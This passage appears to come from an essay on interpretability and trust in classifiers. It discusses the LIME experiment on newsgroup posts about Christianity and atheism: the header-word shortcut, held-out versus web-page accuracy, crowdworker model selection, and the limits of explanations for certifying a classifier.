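Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once people use it. The second kind is worth dividing further, because a model can deserve trust on data that resembles its training data but not on other data. Their experiment with newsgroup posts shows how much a model's trustworthiness can differ between the two.

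The classifier labeled posts as coming from a group about Christianity or one about atheism. It labeled 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, not far above guessing. A second classifier, trained after they had removed many such words, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

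For someone who only wants to sort more posts from the same newsgroups, the first classifier is the better choice. Held-out accuracy is the right evidence for trusting it on this task, and the shortcut helps as long as the headers stay the same. Even a single prediction that rests on "Posting" is likely to be correct there. TOKI would probably label that prediction untrustworthy, and a user who rejected predictions on that basis would discard many correct answers.

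The classifier with the higher held-out accuracy did worse on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowdworkers explanations from both classifiers and asked which would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and more did so when an algorithm had picked a varied set of examples. In a related simulation, the researchers planted ten artificial words that went with a label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then looked for pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy was nearly equal but whose test accuracy differed by at least five points. LIME helped a simulated user pick the better of the two, but the researchers again assumed that the user would recognize every artificial word that appeared in an explanation.

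Picking the better of two classifiers is easier than certifying one. The classifier that the crowdworkers rightly preferred still got almost a third of the web pages wrong, and they could not have learned that error rate from its explanations. Worst-group accuracy, which Zhou and Zhu report for CCR, estimates performance on new data, but only on data in which one known shortcut becomes less reliable. To find out how a classifier does on web pages, someone has to collect and label web pages, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with 819 from each class.
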